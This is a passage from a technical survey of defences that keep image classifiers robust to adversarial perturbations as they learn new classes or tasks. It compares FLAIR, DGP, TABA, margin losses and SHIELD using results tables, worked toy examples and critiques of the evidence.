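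This doesn't refute the original result, since Cho and colleagues had to guess some training details. But the two implementations of plain adversarial training, without TABA, differ by nine points under AutoAttack, three times the improvement that Bai and colleagues attribute to TABA. A defender would probably gain more from tuning the baseline than from adding the mixtures, and should reproduce TABA's benefit before relying on it.

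### Matching how the old network responds to attacks

Cho and colleagues' defence, FLAIR, addresses the conflict between classification and distillation described earlier. PGD makes this conflict worse because it often alters an image of a new class to raise the logit of an old class. If PGD raises the "automobile" logit for a truck, the classification loss pushes that logit back down, which can also lower it for real automobiles.

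FLAIR avoids this direct conflict by applying the classification loss only to the new classes' outputs, so that distillation alone controls the old ones. The distillation target for a new image can still be poor. If the old network gives an altered image of a truck a high score for "automobile", the new network learns to reproduce that score as well as a high one for "truck", so the margin between the two may be small.

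The second part of FLAIR concerns the flatness that a robust network loses when it moves on to new classes and its training no longer covers most old images. Cho and colleagues measure the change with the gradient $\nabla f$ and the matrix of second derivatives $\mathbf H$ (the Hessian), which describes curvature. With $T$ tasks and $f_i$ the network after task $i$, they compute

$$\text{GF}=\frac1{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\mathbb E\big\|\nabla f_T(x)-\nabla f_i(x)\big\|_2,\qquad \text{HF}=\frac1{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\mathbb E\big\|\mathbf H_T(x)-\mathbf H_i(x)\big\|_F,$$

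where $x$ runs over the test images of task $i$. Strictly, these measure any change in shape, so a network that had become flatter would also get high values.

Matching whole gradients and Hessians during training would be expensive. FLAIR instead compares how much an attack $\delta$ changes each network's output. For a small $\delta$,

$$\Delta f(x)=f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx\nabla f(x)^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\mathbf H(x)\,\delta,$$

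so the difference between the attacked and the clean output carries information about both slope and curvature. The full loss for task $t$ is

$$\ell_{\text{BCE}}\big(f_t^{\text{new}}(x_{\text{adv}}),y\big)+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{BCE}}\big(f_t^{\text{old}}(x_{\text{adv}}),f_{t-1}(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\beta\,D\big(\Delta f_t,\Delta f_{t-1}\big),$$

where "new" and "old" select the outputs for those classes, $\ell_{\text{BCE}}$ is the binary cross-entropy, which treats each output as a separate yes-or-no question, and $D$ measures the difference between the two responses. Cho and colleagues set $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=2$.

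The cat from the two-value classifier shows why the loss needs its last two terms. The old weights are $(2,-1)$ with $b=0$, so the clean score is 0.6, and it falls to 0.3 if an attacker changes each value by 0.1. Suppose the new weights are $(3,-2)$ with $b=0.1$, so the clean score is 0.8 and the same attack lowers it to 0.3. Both networks give the altered input the same score, so distillation on that input adds no penalty. But the attack lowers the new network's score by 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the old network, and the last term penalises that difference. The penalty is justified because the change to each value needed to fool the classifier has dropped from 0.2 to 0.16.

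The last term alone would miss a fall in $b$. If the weights stay at $(2,-1)$ and $b$ falls to −0.5, the attack still lowers the score by 0.3, but the clean score is only 0.1, so a change of about 0.03 is enough to fool the classifier. Distillation on the altered input detects this change in $b$.

The Taylor argument is weaker for a real network than for this example. Each training step compares the old and new networks in a single attack direction, so they can agree in that direction and differ in others. The comparison also uses only images available at the current stage. Without a buffer, these all belong to new classes, so FLAIR preserves the old network's response around trucks, which may not preserve it around cats.

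The measurements suggest that the last term helps keep gradients and Hessians stable to some extent. On CIFAR-10 without a buffer, it reduced gradient change from 0.964 to 0.582 and Hessian change from 1.139 to 0.665, compared with 1.641 and 2.184 for plain adversarial training. It made less difference on CIFAR-100, where gradient change fell from 0.561 to 0.492.

### What FLAIR achieves

FLAIR+ adds stronger data augmentation (AutoAugment or RandAugment, which apply changes such as rotations and colour shifts) to compensate for the lack of training data. The following results use 2,000 stored images and a budget of 8/255. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, LUCIR is a replay method that rebalances old and new classes, and AdaAD trains the new network to match the old network's outputs on both clean and altered images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, and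 the average change in robust accuracy on a task from the stage when it was learned to the end of training. Cho and colleagues measured this change with 20-step PGD, and negative values are losses.

| Method, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer only | 52.73 / 23.86 / −59.35 | 19.32 / 7.20 / −29.24 | 62.76 / 18.62 / −56.38 |
| AdaAD distillation | 52.06 / 27.10 / −56.16 | 20.19 / 7.66 / −35.03 | 56.25 / 15.78 / −57.13 |
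| iCaRL | 57.78 / 25.87 / −13.51 | 36.47 / 8.20 / −17.92 | 76.47 / 17.13 / −38.59 |
| LUCIR | 62.90 / 26.12 / −30.71 | 23.88 / 7.74 / −24.91 | 61.04 / 20.28 / −51.45 |
| TABA | 59.94 / 24.18 / −18.75 | 28.44 / 7.16 / −22.06 | 60.30 / 12.03 / −35.12 |
| FLAIR | 63.81 / 27.65 / −12.08 | 38.66 / 13.45 / −7.87 | 80.83 / 29.77 / −1.58 |
| FLAIR+ | 61.29 / 30.06 / −12.49 | 38.04 / 14.43 / −8.43 | 83.83 / 40.10 / −2.74 |

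FLAIR has the highest average robust accuracy on all three datasets, even without the extra augmentation. On CIFAR-10, it leads AdaAD by only 0.55 points under AutoAttack, about as much as FLAIR's own runs varied around their mean. The two methods differ much more in forgetting, with robust accuracy on earlier tasks falling by an average of 56 points for AdaAD and 12 for FLAIR. AdaAD's robustness is concentrated in the most recent classes, which the averages don't show.

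Comparing FLAIR+ with unaugmented baselines overstates its lead. When Cho and colleagues gave the baselines the same augmentation, LUCIR reached 29.81% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, against 30.06% for FLAIR+, and iCaRL reached 13.61% on CIFAR-100, against 14.43%. FLAIR+ keeps a large lead only on SVHN, where it reaches 40.10% against 33.16% for TABA, which augmentation raised from 12.03%. On MobileNetV2, a smaller architecture, even unaugmented LUCIR beats FLAIR+ under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 29.00% to 28.07%. But FLAIR+ forgets less in all of these CIFAR comparisons, by about 40 points against LUCIR, which gives a defender who cares about every class more reason to use it than the averages suggest.

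With 500 stored images instead of 2,000, FLAIR+'s accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 falls to 24.74%. On Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes in ten stages and 2,000 stored images, its accuracy is 7.78%, about twice that of TABA or iCaRL, but it still misclassifies more than nine out of ten attacked images.

FLAIR also works without a buffer, so a defender who isn't allowed to keep old data can use it. In that setting on CIFAR-10, it has a clean accuracy of 43.64%, compared with 18.98% for plain adversarial training, and loses 22 points of robust accuracy per earlier task, compared with 72. Their average accuracies under AutoAttack are much closer, at 17.02% for FLAIR and 16.27% for plain adversarial training. This is probably because plain adversarial training has forgotten everything except the last two classes, as its low clean accuracy suggests. A robust accuracy of 81% on those two classes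 and zero on the other eight would give almost exactly its average.

FLAIR forgets less than plain adversarial training, but it is also less robust on tasks it has just learned. Its final PGD average over five tasks is 18.42% and its average loss is 22.09 points, so its robust accuracy on the first four tasks can't have averaged more than about 45% when each was new. For plain adversarial training, the same calculation gives at least 72%. Part of this gap would appear with any method that remembers old classes, because a network that has forgotten them has fewer wrong answers it could give.

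An ablation on CIFAR-10 without a buffer tests the components separately. "Separated distillation" refers to the first two terms of the loss and "response matching" to the last.

| Components | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 19.02 | 16.42 | 16.38 | −72.00 |
| Separated distillation | 40.24 | 16.60 | 15.84 | −28.41 |
| Response matching | 41.16 | 17.57 | 16.24 | −31.21 |
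| Separated distillation and response matching | 43.64 | 18.42 | 17.02 | −22.09 |
| Separated distillation and augmentation | 40.23 | 20.10 | 18.07 | −33.79 |
| All three | 44.22 | 22.42 | 20.46 | −24.66 |

Augmentation alone barely reduces forgetting, but it adds 3.4 points under AutoAttack when added to the other two components. Response matching adds 1 to 2.5 points and cuts forgetting by 6 to 9 points. The flatness argument therefore explains part of FLAIR's success, mostly its lower forgetting, while ordinary augmentation contributes at least as much to its average robust accuracy.

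### Blocking weight updates that affect old tasks

Ru and colleagues assume that no old data remain available. Their method, Double Gradient Projection (DGP), extends Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), a method against ordinary forgetting. Each layer $l$ multiplies its input, a matrix $X^l$ with one row per image, by the weights $W^l$. If an update $\Delta W^l$ satisfies

$$X^l\,\Delta W^l=0$$

for the images of an old task, the layer's output for those images doesn't change. If this holds in every layer, neither do the network's answers.

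The cat example shows why this is not enough for robustness. The cat's input is $(0.5,\,0.4)$, so the condition allows any weight change with $0.5\,\Delta w_1+0.4\,\Delta w_2=0$, such as moving from $(2,-1)$ to $(2.4,-1.5)$. The score stays at 0.6, but the sensitivity rises from 3 to 3.9, so the change needed to fool the classifier falls from 0.2 to about 0.15.

DGP therefore adds a second condition. It protects the derivative of each layer's input with respect to the original image $X$:

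$$\frac{\partial X^l}{\partial X}\,\Delta W^l=0$$

If both conditions hold in every layer, the network's output and its gradient at each old image stay the same. The margin and sensitivity therefore don't change, and neither does the approximate safe distance.

This preserves robustness but doesn't create it. Ru and colleagues first make the network robust on each task, either by adversarial training with FGSM or by input gradient regularisation, which adds the size of the loss's gradient to the training objective:

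$$H(y,\hat y)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x H(y,\hat y)\big\|,$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy and $\lambda$ here sets the strength of the penalty. Both methods smooth the network's response around each image, and DGP tries to keep it smooth.

A network can't satisfy the conditions exactly for many images without ceasing to learn. After each task, DGP feeds a sample of images through the network and uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of each layer's inputs. It puts them in a pool $P^l$. It then does the same for the derivatives. While the network learns the next task, the algorithm removes the part of each update $G^l$ that lies in the protected directions:

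$$G^l\leftarrow G^l-G^l P^l (P^l)^\top$$

The full matrix of derivatives is very large, so DGP first adds up the derivatives over all pixels. This weakens the guarantee, because DGP then preserves only the sum of the gradient's components and not each one. For example, the weights $(2,-1)$ and $(3,-2)$ both add up to 1, but the sensitivity is 3 for the first and 5 for the second. In a network with thousands of inputs, many such changes would also leave the clean score unchanged.

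The other compromise is to give each task its own first layer. The derivative of the image with respect to itself is the identity matrix, so the second condition would forbid any change to a shared first layer, and Ru and colleagues found that freezing it seriously reduced the network's ability to learn. Testing then requires knowing which task each image belongs to, so the method can't be used in the class-incremental setting.

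### How well projection preserves robustness

Ru and colleagues tested DGP on sequences of ten tasks and averaged the results over five runs. Each task in Rotated MNIST turns the digits by a new angle, instead of shuffling their pixels as Permuted MNIST does. The baselines include EWC and GEM. GEM stores old images and corrects updates that would raise the loss on them. These networks all use input gradient regularisation. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

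| Method | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 36.8 / 14.1 | 32.3 / 14.1 | 19.4 / 10.3 |
| EWC | 84.9 / 39.4 | 80.7 / 45.1 | 30.5 / 12.6 |
| GEM | 96.4 / 12.1 | 96.7 / 11.9 | 47.7 / 21.2 |
| GPM | 97.2 / 70.4 | 97.1 / 68.8 | 53.7 / 34.4 |
| DGP | 97.6 / 81.6 | 98.1 / 81.6 | 48.0 / 36.6 |

GEM keeps nearly all its clean accuracy on MNIST but almost none of its robust accuracy, so clean accuracy would be a very poor guide to security. DGP gains 11 to 13 points over GPM under AutoAttack on MNIST, but only 2.2 points on CIFAR-100, where it also loses 5.7 points of clean accuracy. Most of the protection on CIFAR-100 comes from GPM's original condition, which wasn't designed for robustness.

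DGP looks better on CIFAR-100 when robust accuracy is divided by clean accuracy. Of the images each method classified correctly without an attack, AutoAttack fooled GPM on about 36% and DGP on about 24%. DGP's additional condition seems to work as intended, but it also restricts learning, because DGP protects more directions than GPM and so leaves less room for new tasks.

DGP was tested with small perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack could change each pixel by at most 2/255, a quarter of the budget used to test FLAIR and TABA. At larger budgets, all methods, including DGP, lost much of their robustness after two or three new tasks, which Ru and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The evidence therefore supports DGP only against weak attacks on a task-incremental classifier.

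The separate first layers also make the MNIST results less impressive. The network has layers of 256, 256 and 10 units without bias terms, so the first layer contains 200,704 of the 268,800 weights, and about three quarters of the network is new for every task. With Permuted MNIST, a separate first layer could in principle undo the shuffling completely, so the later layers would never need to change. The baselines also use separate first layers, so the ranking is fair, but a classifier that shares its first layer across tasks would probably do worse.

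The FGSM results on CIFAR-100 appear to be wrong, because all eight methods are more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. DGP, for example, reaches 67.2% under attack and 48.0% without. FGSM can occasionally correct a wrong answer by accident, but not on this scale, so these figures shouldn't count as evidence of robustness.

DGP stores no images between tasks, but its memory use isn't negligible. Ru and colleagues give no figure in bytes, but the architecture limits the size of each layer's pool. The widest protected layer of the CIFAR network has 2,048 inputs, so its pool can hold at most 2,048 vectors of that length. At four bytes per number, a full pool takes about 17 megabytes, the size of about 5,500 uncompressed CIFAR images. When the pool is full, DGP discards the less important directions to make room, which weakens the protection of old tasks. Each task also adds its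 own first layer and, on CIFAR-100, its own output layer.

### New training as an attack on old knowledge

*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* gives a reason to expect that such projections leave a gap. Its comparison of new training to an attack rests on how closely the new task's update, $\Delta\theta$, aligns with the directions in which the old loss curves most steeply. With $d$ weights and $\mathbf H_1$ the Hessian of the old loss with respect to the weights, the alignment is

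$$\alpha=d\cdot\frac{\Delta\theta^\top\mathbf H_1\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{tr}(\mathbf H_1)\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2}.$$

A random update has an average alignment of 1. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and the old loss curves in only one direction. A random update would put about a thousandth of its squared length in that direction. An update that puts 10% of its squared length there has an alignment of 100 and raises the old loss about 100 times as much as a random update of the same length.

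In real networks, nearly 10% of the update fell on the steepest 0.06% of directions, and alignment was about 1,000. This happened in a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer. It happened even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similarity between the tasks can't fully explain it.

The proposed cause is the structure that training leaves in the weights. After training on the old task, each weight matrix passes on mainly a few directions and nearly cancels the rest. A layer's gradient combines the signal from earlier layers with the error signal from later ones. Both signals pass through these matrices, as do the quantities that determine where the old loss is steep, so the new update and the steep directions end up in the same small part of the weight space. A single-layer network has no other layers to cause this, and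 in experiments with linear networks, the effect appeared only with two or more layers.

GPM and similar methods constrain updates using only a layer's inputs, which come from earlier layers. They reduced alignment from about 1,000 to about 100 but didn't deal with the error signal from later layers. The proposed remedy, backGP, adds a projection on that side. Applied to GPM with a modern architecture and a regulariser that helps learning, it changed the results on clean images as follows:

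| Benchmark | Final accuracy, GPM | With backGP | Change on earlier tasks, GPM | With backGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 80.19 | 86.32 | −8.97 | −0.85 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 77.56 | 89.75 | −14.89 | −0.35 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 25 tasks | 63.49 | 72.70 | −13.55 | −0.06 |

DGP probably has the same gap. Its second condition protects more quantities than GPM does, but it also derives them from the layer's inputs, and nothing in DGP constrains updates according to the error signal from later layers. The gap should be widest in the early layers, where the inputs still vary in many directions and the existing projection removes little of the alignment. DGP's separate first layers avoid the problem in the first layer, which may be an unintended benefit.

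Adding backGP to DGP is therefore an obvious experiment, but it would restrict learning further, and DGP already loses clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by protecting more directions than GPM. It also might not preserve robustness, because all these measurements concern the loss on clean images. The loss on attacked images may be steep in other directions, so an update that avoids the steep directions for clean images could still increase it. Computing the alignment with the Hessian of the old task's adversarial loss would show whether robustness forgetting has the same cause. The theory can't answer this question because it covers only deep linear networks and the first step of new training.

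### What each method needs and where it fails

| Method | What the defender keeps | Task identity at test time | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TABA | 2,000 images and the previous network | Not needed | No mixtures between two old classes; the replication found no benefit |
| FLAIR | The previous network, with or without stored images | Not needed | Learns new tasks less robustly; low robust accuracy with many classes |
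| DGP | Protected directions and some separate layers per task | Needed | Tested only with small budgets on CIFAR-100; runs out of room for new tasks |

The previous network is easy to keep because it is normally still in use while its successor trains. A buffer of 2,000 CIFAR images takes about six megabytes, less than DGP's pool could need for a single layer, so a rule against keeping data is again a better reason than limited storage to avoid a buffer. Ru and colleagues' protected directions also come from old images, so a defender under a strict privacy rule would have to check whether storing those directions is acceptable.

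The robust accuracies aren't directly comparable across the studies. On CIFAR-100, DGP reached 36.6% when choosing among ten classes under a budget of 2/255, while FLAIR+ reached 14.43% when choosing among a hundred under 8/255. For a class-incremental classifier, FLAIR has the best support of the three, as DGP is ruled out and TABA's benefit is in doubt. Nobody has yet compared FLAIR and DGP under the same conditions with the task known at test time.

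FLAIR and DGP both try to keep the network's gradient at each image close to its earlier value, which has the side effect of keeping the alignment $\rho_{ij}$ between versions high. An attack made on a leaked older version then works almost as well as a fresh one. This may partly explain why Kim and Lee still measured success rates of nearly 50% for cross-stage attacks on FLAIR.

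## Widening the margin around each class

FLAIR and DGP preserve whatever robustness a classifier had when it learned a task. A defender can also widen the margin in advance. If every image starts well inside its class's region, later training can move the boundary a little without bringing it within an attacker's reach. Margin losses are meant to achieve this by penalising the network whenever the correct class's score doesn't exceed the others by enough.

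### A penalty for narrow wins

Cross-entropy already rewards a larger lead, but more and more weakly. With two classes and a margin of $m$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Its pull on the margin is $1/(1+e^{m})$, which drops from 0.5 at a margin of zero to less than 0.05 at a margin of three. A margin loss adds a second term, usually a hinge:

$$\ell_{\text{margin}}(x)=\max\big(0,\;\mu-m(x)\big)$$

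Here $\mu$ is the lead that the designer requires. The hinge pulls with constant strength until the lead reaches $\mu$, then stops. With $\mu=2$, two images of automobiles give these values:

| Logits (automobile, truck, ship) | Lead | Cross-entropy | Hinge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0, 4.4, 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| 5.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.07 | 0 |

The network classifies both images correctly, but only the first costs it a hinge penalty.

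In an incremental classifier, the designer can apply the hinge only to the pairs of classes most at risk, such as an old class and a new one. Ayromlou, Tsang and colleagues (2024), in *CCSI*, do this for medical images, where privacy rules often forbid keeping old data. Their method recreates images of the old classes by starting from each class's average image and adjusting the pixels until the old network recognises the class. For such an image $x$ of class $y$, the margin loss is

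$$\sum_{k\in\mathcal{C}_n}\max\big(0,\;\mu-\cos(\theta_y,f(x))+\cos(\theta_k,f(x))\big),$$

where $\mathcal{C}_n$ contains the new classes, $f(x)$ is the vector of features that enters the final layer, and $\theta_k$ is that layer's weight vector for class $k$. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.5 and the cosine is 0.8 for the image's own class, 0.6 for one new class and 0.1 for another. The penalty is then 0.3, all of it from the first new class.

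On BloodMNIST, whose eight classes were split into four stages, the full method finished with an accuracy of 79.10%, compared with 68.50% without the margin loss. After the second stage, the version without the margin loss was slightly ahead, at 87.91% against 87.14%. These accuracies are for unmodified images, because Ayromlou and colleagues designed the loss to reduce forgetting, not to stop an attacker.

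*Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) also targets forgetting, but creates extra training points near the boundary. It mixes a prototype of an old class with a point from a competing class and gives the prototype more than half the weight, so the mixture approaches the boundary without crossing it. TABA's mixtures lie almost exactly on the boundary. Mi and colleagues adjust the logits separately for past, current and future classes, which works like a class-dependent margin.

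### Why a larger lead may be worth nothing

A hinge on the logits has a loophole, because the safe distance depends on the margin divided by the network's sensitivity. The cat at $(0.5,\,0.4)$ had a score of 0.6 under the weights $(2,-1)$. If the designer requires a lead of 1.2, the penalty is 0.6, and training can remove it in several ways:

| Weights | Score | Hinge penalty | Sensitivity | Change needed to fool the classifier |
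|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,-1)$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.20 |
| $(4,-2)$ | 1.2 | 0 | 6 | 0.20 |
| $(6,-4.5)$ | 1.2 | 0 | 10.5 | 0.11 |
| $(2,\,0.5)$ | 1.2 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.48 |

The hinge loss is the same in the last three rows, but in one the classifier is more than twice as robust as before, in another it is no more robust, and in the third it is almost twice as fragile. Doubling the weights is an easy way to satisfy the hinge, and it also lowers the cross-entropy.

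CCSI partly closes the loophole by using cosines, which don't change when the final layer's weights or its input features are multiplied by a constant. But the earlier layers can still become more sensitive, so that a small change to the image turns the feature vector sharply towards another class.

Applying the hinge to an attacked image would help more. If an attacker changes each value by 0.1, the scores in the last three rows fall to 0.6, 0.15 and 0.95, so the fragile classifier gets the largest penalty. Dai and colleagues instead account for sensitivity with a regularisation term that limits how far attacks move the logits. They prove that the difference in a model's robustness to two attacks is bounded by how far each attack moves them.

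### Measuring the margin in the input

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, avoid the loophole by enlarging the distance to the boundary itself. Their defender faces one new attack after another and has only a few examples of each. According to a summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes, the adversarial margin loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADM}}(x)=-\min_{\hat x}\|\hat x-x\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad m(\hat x)=0 ,$$

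where $\hat x$ is the nearest input at which the correct class ties with a rival. With the $L_\infty$ distance, the four classifiers in the table above would have losses of −0.20, −0.20, −0.11 and −0.48, which ranks them correctly. Unlike the hinge, this loss has no level at which it stops pushing.

Training can only approximate the nearest point where two classes tie, using repeated gradient steps as in PGD. If the search misses that point, it overestimates the distance to the boundary. Training could therefore lower the loss by making the boundary harder to find instead of moving it further away. This would be a form of gradient obfuscation, in which a model appears more robust than it is because its gradients mislead the attack.

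The margin loss acts only during pre-training, on clean images. The network then learns each attack from ten altered images per class, while two other components preserve its robustness to earlier attacks.

For each class and each past attack, prototype replay fits a mixture of four Gaussian distributions to the features that enter the final layer. It then replays artificial features drawn from this mixture instead of stored images. Ten images are very few for fitting four distributions. The artificial features also bypass the earlier layers, so replaying them can't correct changes in those layers.

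The balancing loss is meant to stop one attack from dominating the updates. In the Paper Notes summary, the gradient for past attack $i$ gets the weight

$$1-\frac{2\lambda}{n}\,(L_i-\bar L),$$

where $n$ is the number of past attacks, $L_i$ is the replay loss for attack $i$, and $\bar L$ is the average replay loss. With $\lambda=0.1$ and losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, the weights are 1.025 for the first three attacks and 0.925 for the last. The attack that the network handles worst thus gets the least weight. A defender who worries about the worst case would probably want the opposite.

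### How much of the gain comes from the margin

*Supplementary Materials for "Robustness Under Data Scarcity"* compares the method with plain adversarial training and with SSEAT, an earlier defence against sequences of attacks. Each cell lists accuracy on clean data, under PGD and under AutoAttack, after training on the whole sequence.

| Benchmark | Adversarial training | SSEAT | Wang and colleagues |
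|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 attacks | 54.89 / 41.75 / 37.45 | 52.05 / 45.19 / 44.24 | 61.03 / 55.68 / 54.26 |
| ImageNet-1K, 5 attacks | 46.87 / 23.75 / 19.42 | 51.14 / 30.23 / 25.94 | 62.18 / 34.82 / 30.54 |
| ImageNet-1K, 10 attacks | 42.57 / 23.15 / 21.80 | 40.16 / 23.14 / 21.44 | 50.26 / 26.44 / 24.91 |
| ImageNet-1K, 5 attacks, examples from 10 classes each | 37.24 / 16.83 / 13.91 | 42.02 / 22.15 / 18.92 | 58.63 / 30.72 / 25.84 |

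The method leads everywhere, but several comparisons suggest that the margin loss accounts for only a small part of this lead. In the ImageNet-1K ablation, adding the margin loss alone raised clean accuracy by about 9.1 points, but adding it to a network that apparently already had the other two components raised average performance by only about 2.7 points. Both figures come from the Paper Notes summary, which includes advice to check them against the paper.

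The supplement also reports results for the competing methods with the same margin pre-training and Mixup. SSEAT's accuracy under FGSM rises to 38.96%, from an average of 36.28% in the summary, and its clean accuracy rises to 53.12% from 50.65%. Plain adversarial training gains similar amounts. The margin loss therefore seems to add two or three percentage points when the other components are in place, though some of that gain may come from Mixup.

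After this change, the full method's accuracy is only 1.67 points higher than SSEAT's under AutoAttack, but 11.4 points higher on clean images. It is unclear why two components designed to preserve robustness to old attacks mainly improve clean accuracy.

The attacks may also have been weak. On CIFAR-10, SSEAT scores 64.87% under AutoAttack and 63.67% under PGD, and AWP, a variant of adversarial training, scores 64.10% under PGD but only 48.67% under FGSM. If each attack had run afresh on the final network with the same budget, scores should have been lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, and lower under PGD than under FGSM. The testers may have made the altered images on another network, in which case the scores measure resistance to transferred attacks. This would also help explain the 54.26% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, where Chen and colleagues reached only 21.68% under PGD when they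 trained on all the classes at once.

The results for different attack strengths must be mislabelled or wrong, because they show the method's accuracy under 50-step PGD rising from 27.66% to 55.78% when the perturbation budget doubles from 8/255 to 16/255.

### New attacks are not new classes

*Defense without Forgetting* (2024) points out that learning one attack after another is closest to domain-incremental learning, because the classes and their meanings stay the same and an altered image of a cat still looks like a cat.

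Wang and colleagues widen the margins once, at the start, with plenty of clean images from every class, which makes the task much easier. A class-incremental learner has lost most of the images for its old classes, and each new class can reduce the old classes' margins. The experiment with attacks on only ten classes at a time comes closest to this situation, but its network had already learned all thousand ImageNet classes in pre-training. The results therefore don't show whether a wide margin would last as new classes are added.

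### Winning over a whole box of inputs

*SHIELD* takes sensitivity into account by computing the margin over every input that an attacker could reach. With an $L_\infty$ budget, these inputs form a box around the image. Interval bound propagation follows this box through the network. A layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ turns a box with centre $c$ and radius $r$ into one with

$$c'=Wc+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

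where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. An activation function such as ReLU then applies to both ends of each interval.

For the cat with weights $(2,-1)$ and a radius of 0.1, the score has centre 0.6 and radius $3\times0.1=0.3$, so it lies between 0.3 and 0.9. Every score in this interval is positive, which proves that no change within the budget can fool the classifier. After later training moves the weights to $(3,-2)$ and $b$ to −0.3, the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.9, so the proof fails.

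With more classes, the network is certifiably robust at $x$ if the lowest possible logit of the correct class exceeds the highest possible logit of every other class:

$$\underline z_y>\max_{i\neq y}\overline z_i .$$

SHIELD trains for this by combining the ordinary loss with a cross-entropy loss on these pessimistic logits. It doesn't need to generate attacks.

The bounds can be much too wide. Suppose two units both output $x$, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the units as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up over many layers. To limit them, SHIELD uses Interval MixUp, which trains on mixtures of two images from the current task and shrinks the radius to $|2\lambda-1|\,\epsilon$, which is zero for an equal mixture.

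SHIELD prevents forgetting with a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. The hypernetwork turns a short learned vector for each task into a separate classifier for that task. While it learns a new task, a penalty keeps the weights it generates for old tasks close to their earlier values, so SHIELD stores no old images.

### What the boxes add when the task is known

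In the task-incremental setting on Split CIFAR-100, SHIELD with Interval MixUp reached 63.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 36.6% for DGP. SHIELD kept most of this lead without the interval part of its loss, reaching 56.58% according to its supplement. The hypernetwork matters far more than the interval loss. Replacing it with EWC while keeping the interval training reduced clean accuracy from 67.45% to 15.97%.

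The same supplement assumes that Ru and colleagues swapped the clean and FGSM columns in the DGP results on CIFAR-100, where every method was more accurate under FGSM than on clean images. This is plausible, because switching the columns back makes all eight methods more accurate on clean images. DGP's clean accuracy would then be 67.2%, nine points above GPM's instead of 5.7 points below. AutoAttack would fool DGP on about 46% of the images it classifies correctly and GPM on about 41%, so DGP's extra condition would no longer seem to make correct answers harder to attack.

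### What is verified and what is only tested

Verified accuracy counts an image only if the bounds prove that the classifier labels it correctly under every change within the chosen radius. It is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. On four task-incremental benchmarks, *SHIELD* reports that Interval MixUp brought verified accuracy close to clean accuracy. This is stronger evidence than surviving an attack, but only for the radius used in the proof. On CIFAR-100, SHIELD trained with a radius of 0.005, or about 1.3/255. A proof at that radius would not cover the full 2/255 allowed to AutoAttack in Ru and colleagues' tests, whose settings SHIELD adopts.

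*SHIELD* also states a theorem that an image stays certified if later training changes none of its logits by more than $M/2$, where $M$ is the certified margin, the gap between the two sides of the condition above. However, the theorem limits this change only at the clean image, which isn't enough to guarantee certification.

The cat is a counterexample. With weights $(2,-1)$ and a radius of 0.15, its lowest possible score is $0.6-0.45=0.15$, so it is certified. If the weights move to $(3,-2)$ and $b$ to −0.1, its clean score stays at 0.6, so the measured change is zero. But its lowest possible score falls to $0.6-0.75=-0.15$, so an attacker can fool the classifier.

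The theorem would hold if the limit applied to the upper and lower bounds of the logits. The supplement reports that 99% of samples on Split CIFAR-100 met the theorem's condition after the last task. That figure can only refer to images that were certified before, since the network misclassifies about a third of all test images. It also doesn't prove that those images are still certified. A defender should recompute the bounds after every stage, which takes only about two forward passes per image.

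### When the task is unknown

In the class-incremental setting, SHIELD has to guess which task an image belongs to. It generates the classifier for every task, runs all of them on the image and uses the one whose output has the lowest entropy, meaning the most confident one. The supplement compares the results with HNET, an ordinary hypernetwork method without interval training:

| Dataset | SHIELD, clean | SHIELD, AutoAttack | HNET, clean | HNET, AutoAttack |
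|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 97.46 | 79.76 | 93.97 | 3.96 |
| Rotated MNIST | 42.32 | 36.90 | 38.64 | 7.77 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 23.11 | 15.17 | 21.15 | 10.57 |
| Split miniImageNet | 19.16 | 12.66 | 12.84 | 2.06 |

The main weakness is identifying which task an image belongs to. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy is 67.45% when the network is given the task label and 23.11% when it isn't, which suggests that it identifies the right task for only about a third of the images.

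*SHIELD* claims certified robustness in this setting, but these scores come from attacks, not proofs. The bounds for each task guarantee only that the right class scores higher than the others within that task, so an attacker could still make the wrong task's classifier more confident. A proof would also need bounds on the entropy of every classifier.

AutoAttack may not have targeted this choice effectively either. On CIFAR-100, SHIELD's accuracy was lower under PGD than under AutoAttack, at 13.08%, and slightly below HNET's 13.47% under PGD. If both attacks had the same budget, the lower score for each method is the better estimate of its robustness, and SHIELD's lead over HNET shrinks from 4.6 points to 2.5. FLAIR+ reached 14.43% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, probably four times the budget used against SHIELD, although FLAIR+ stores old images and SHIELD doesn't.

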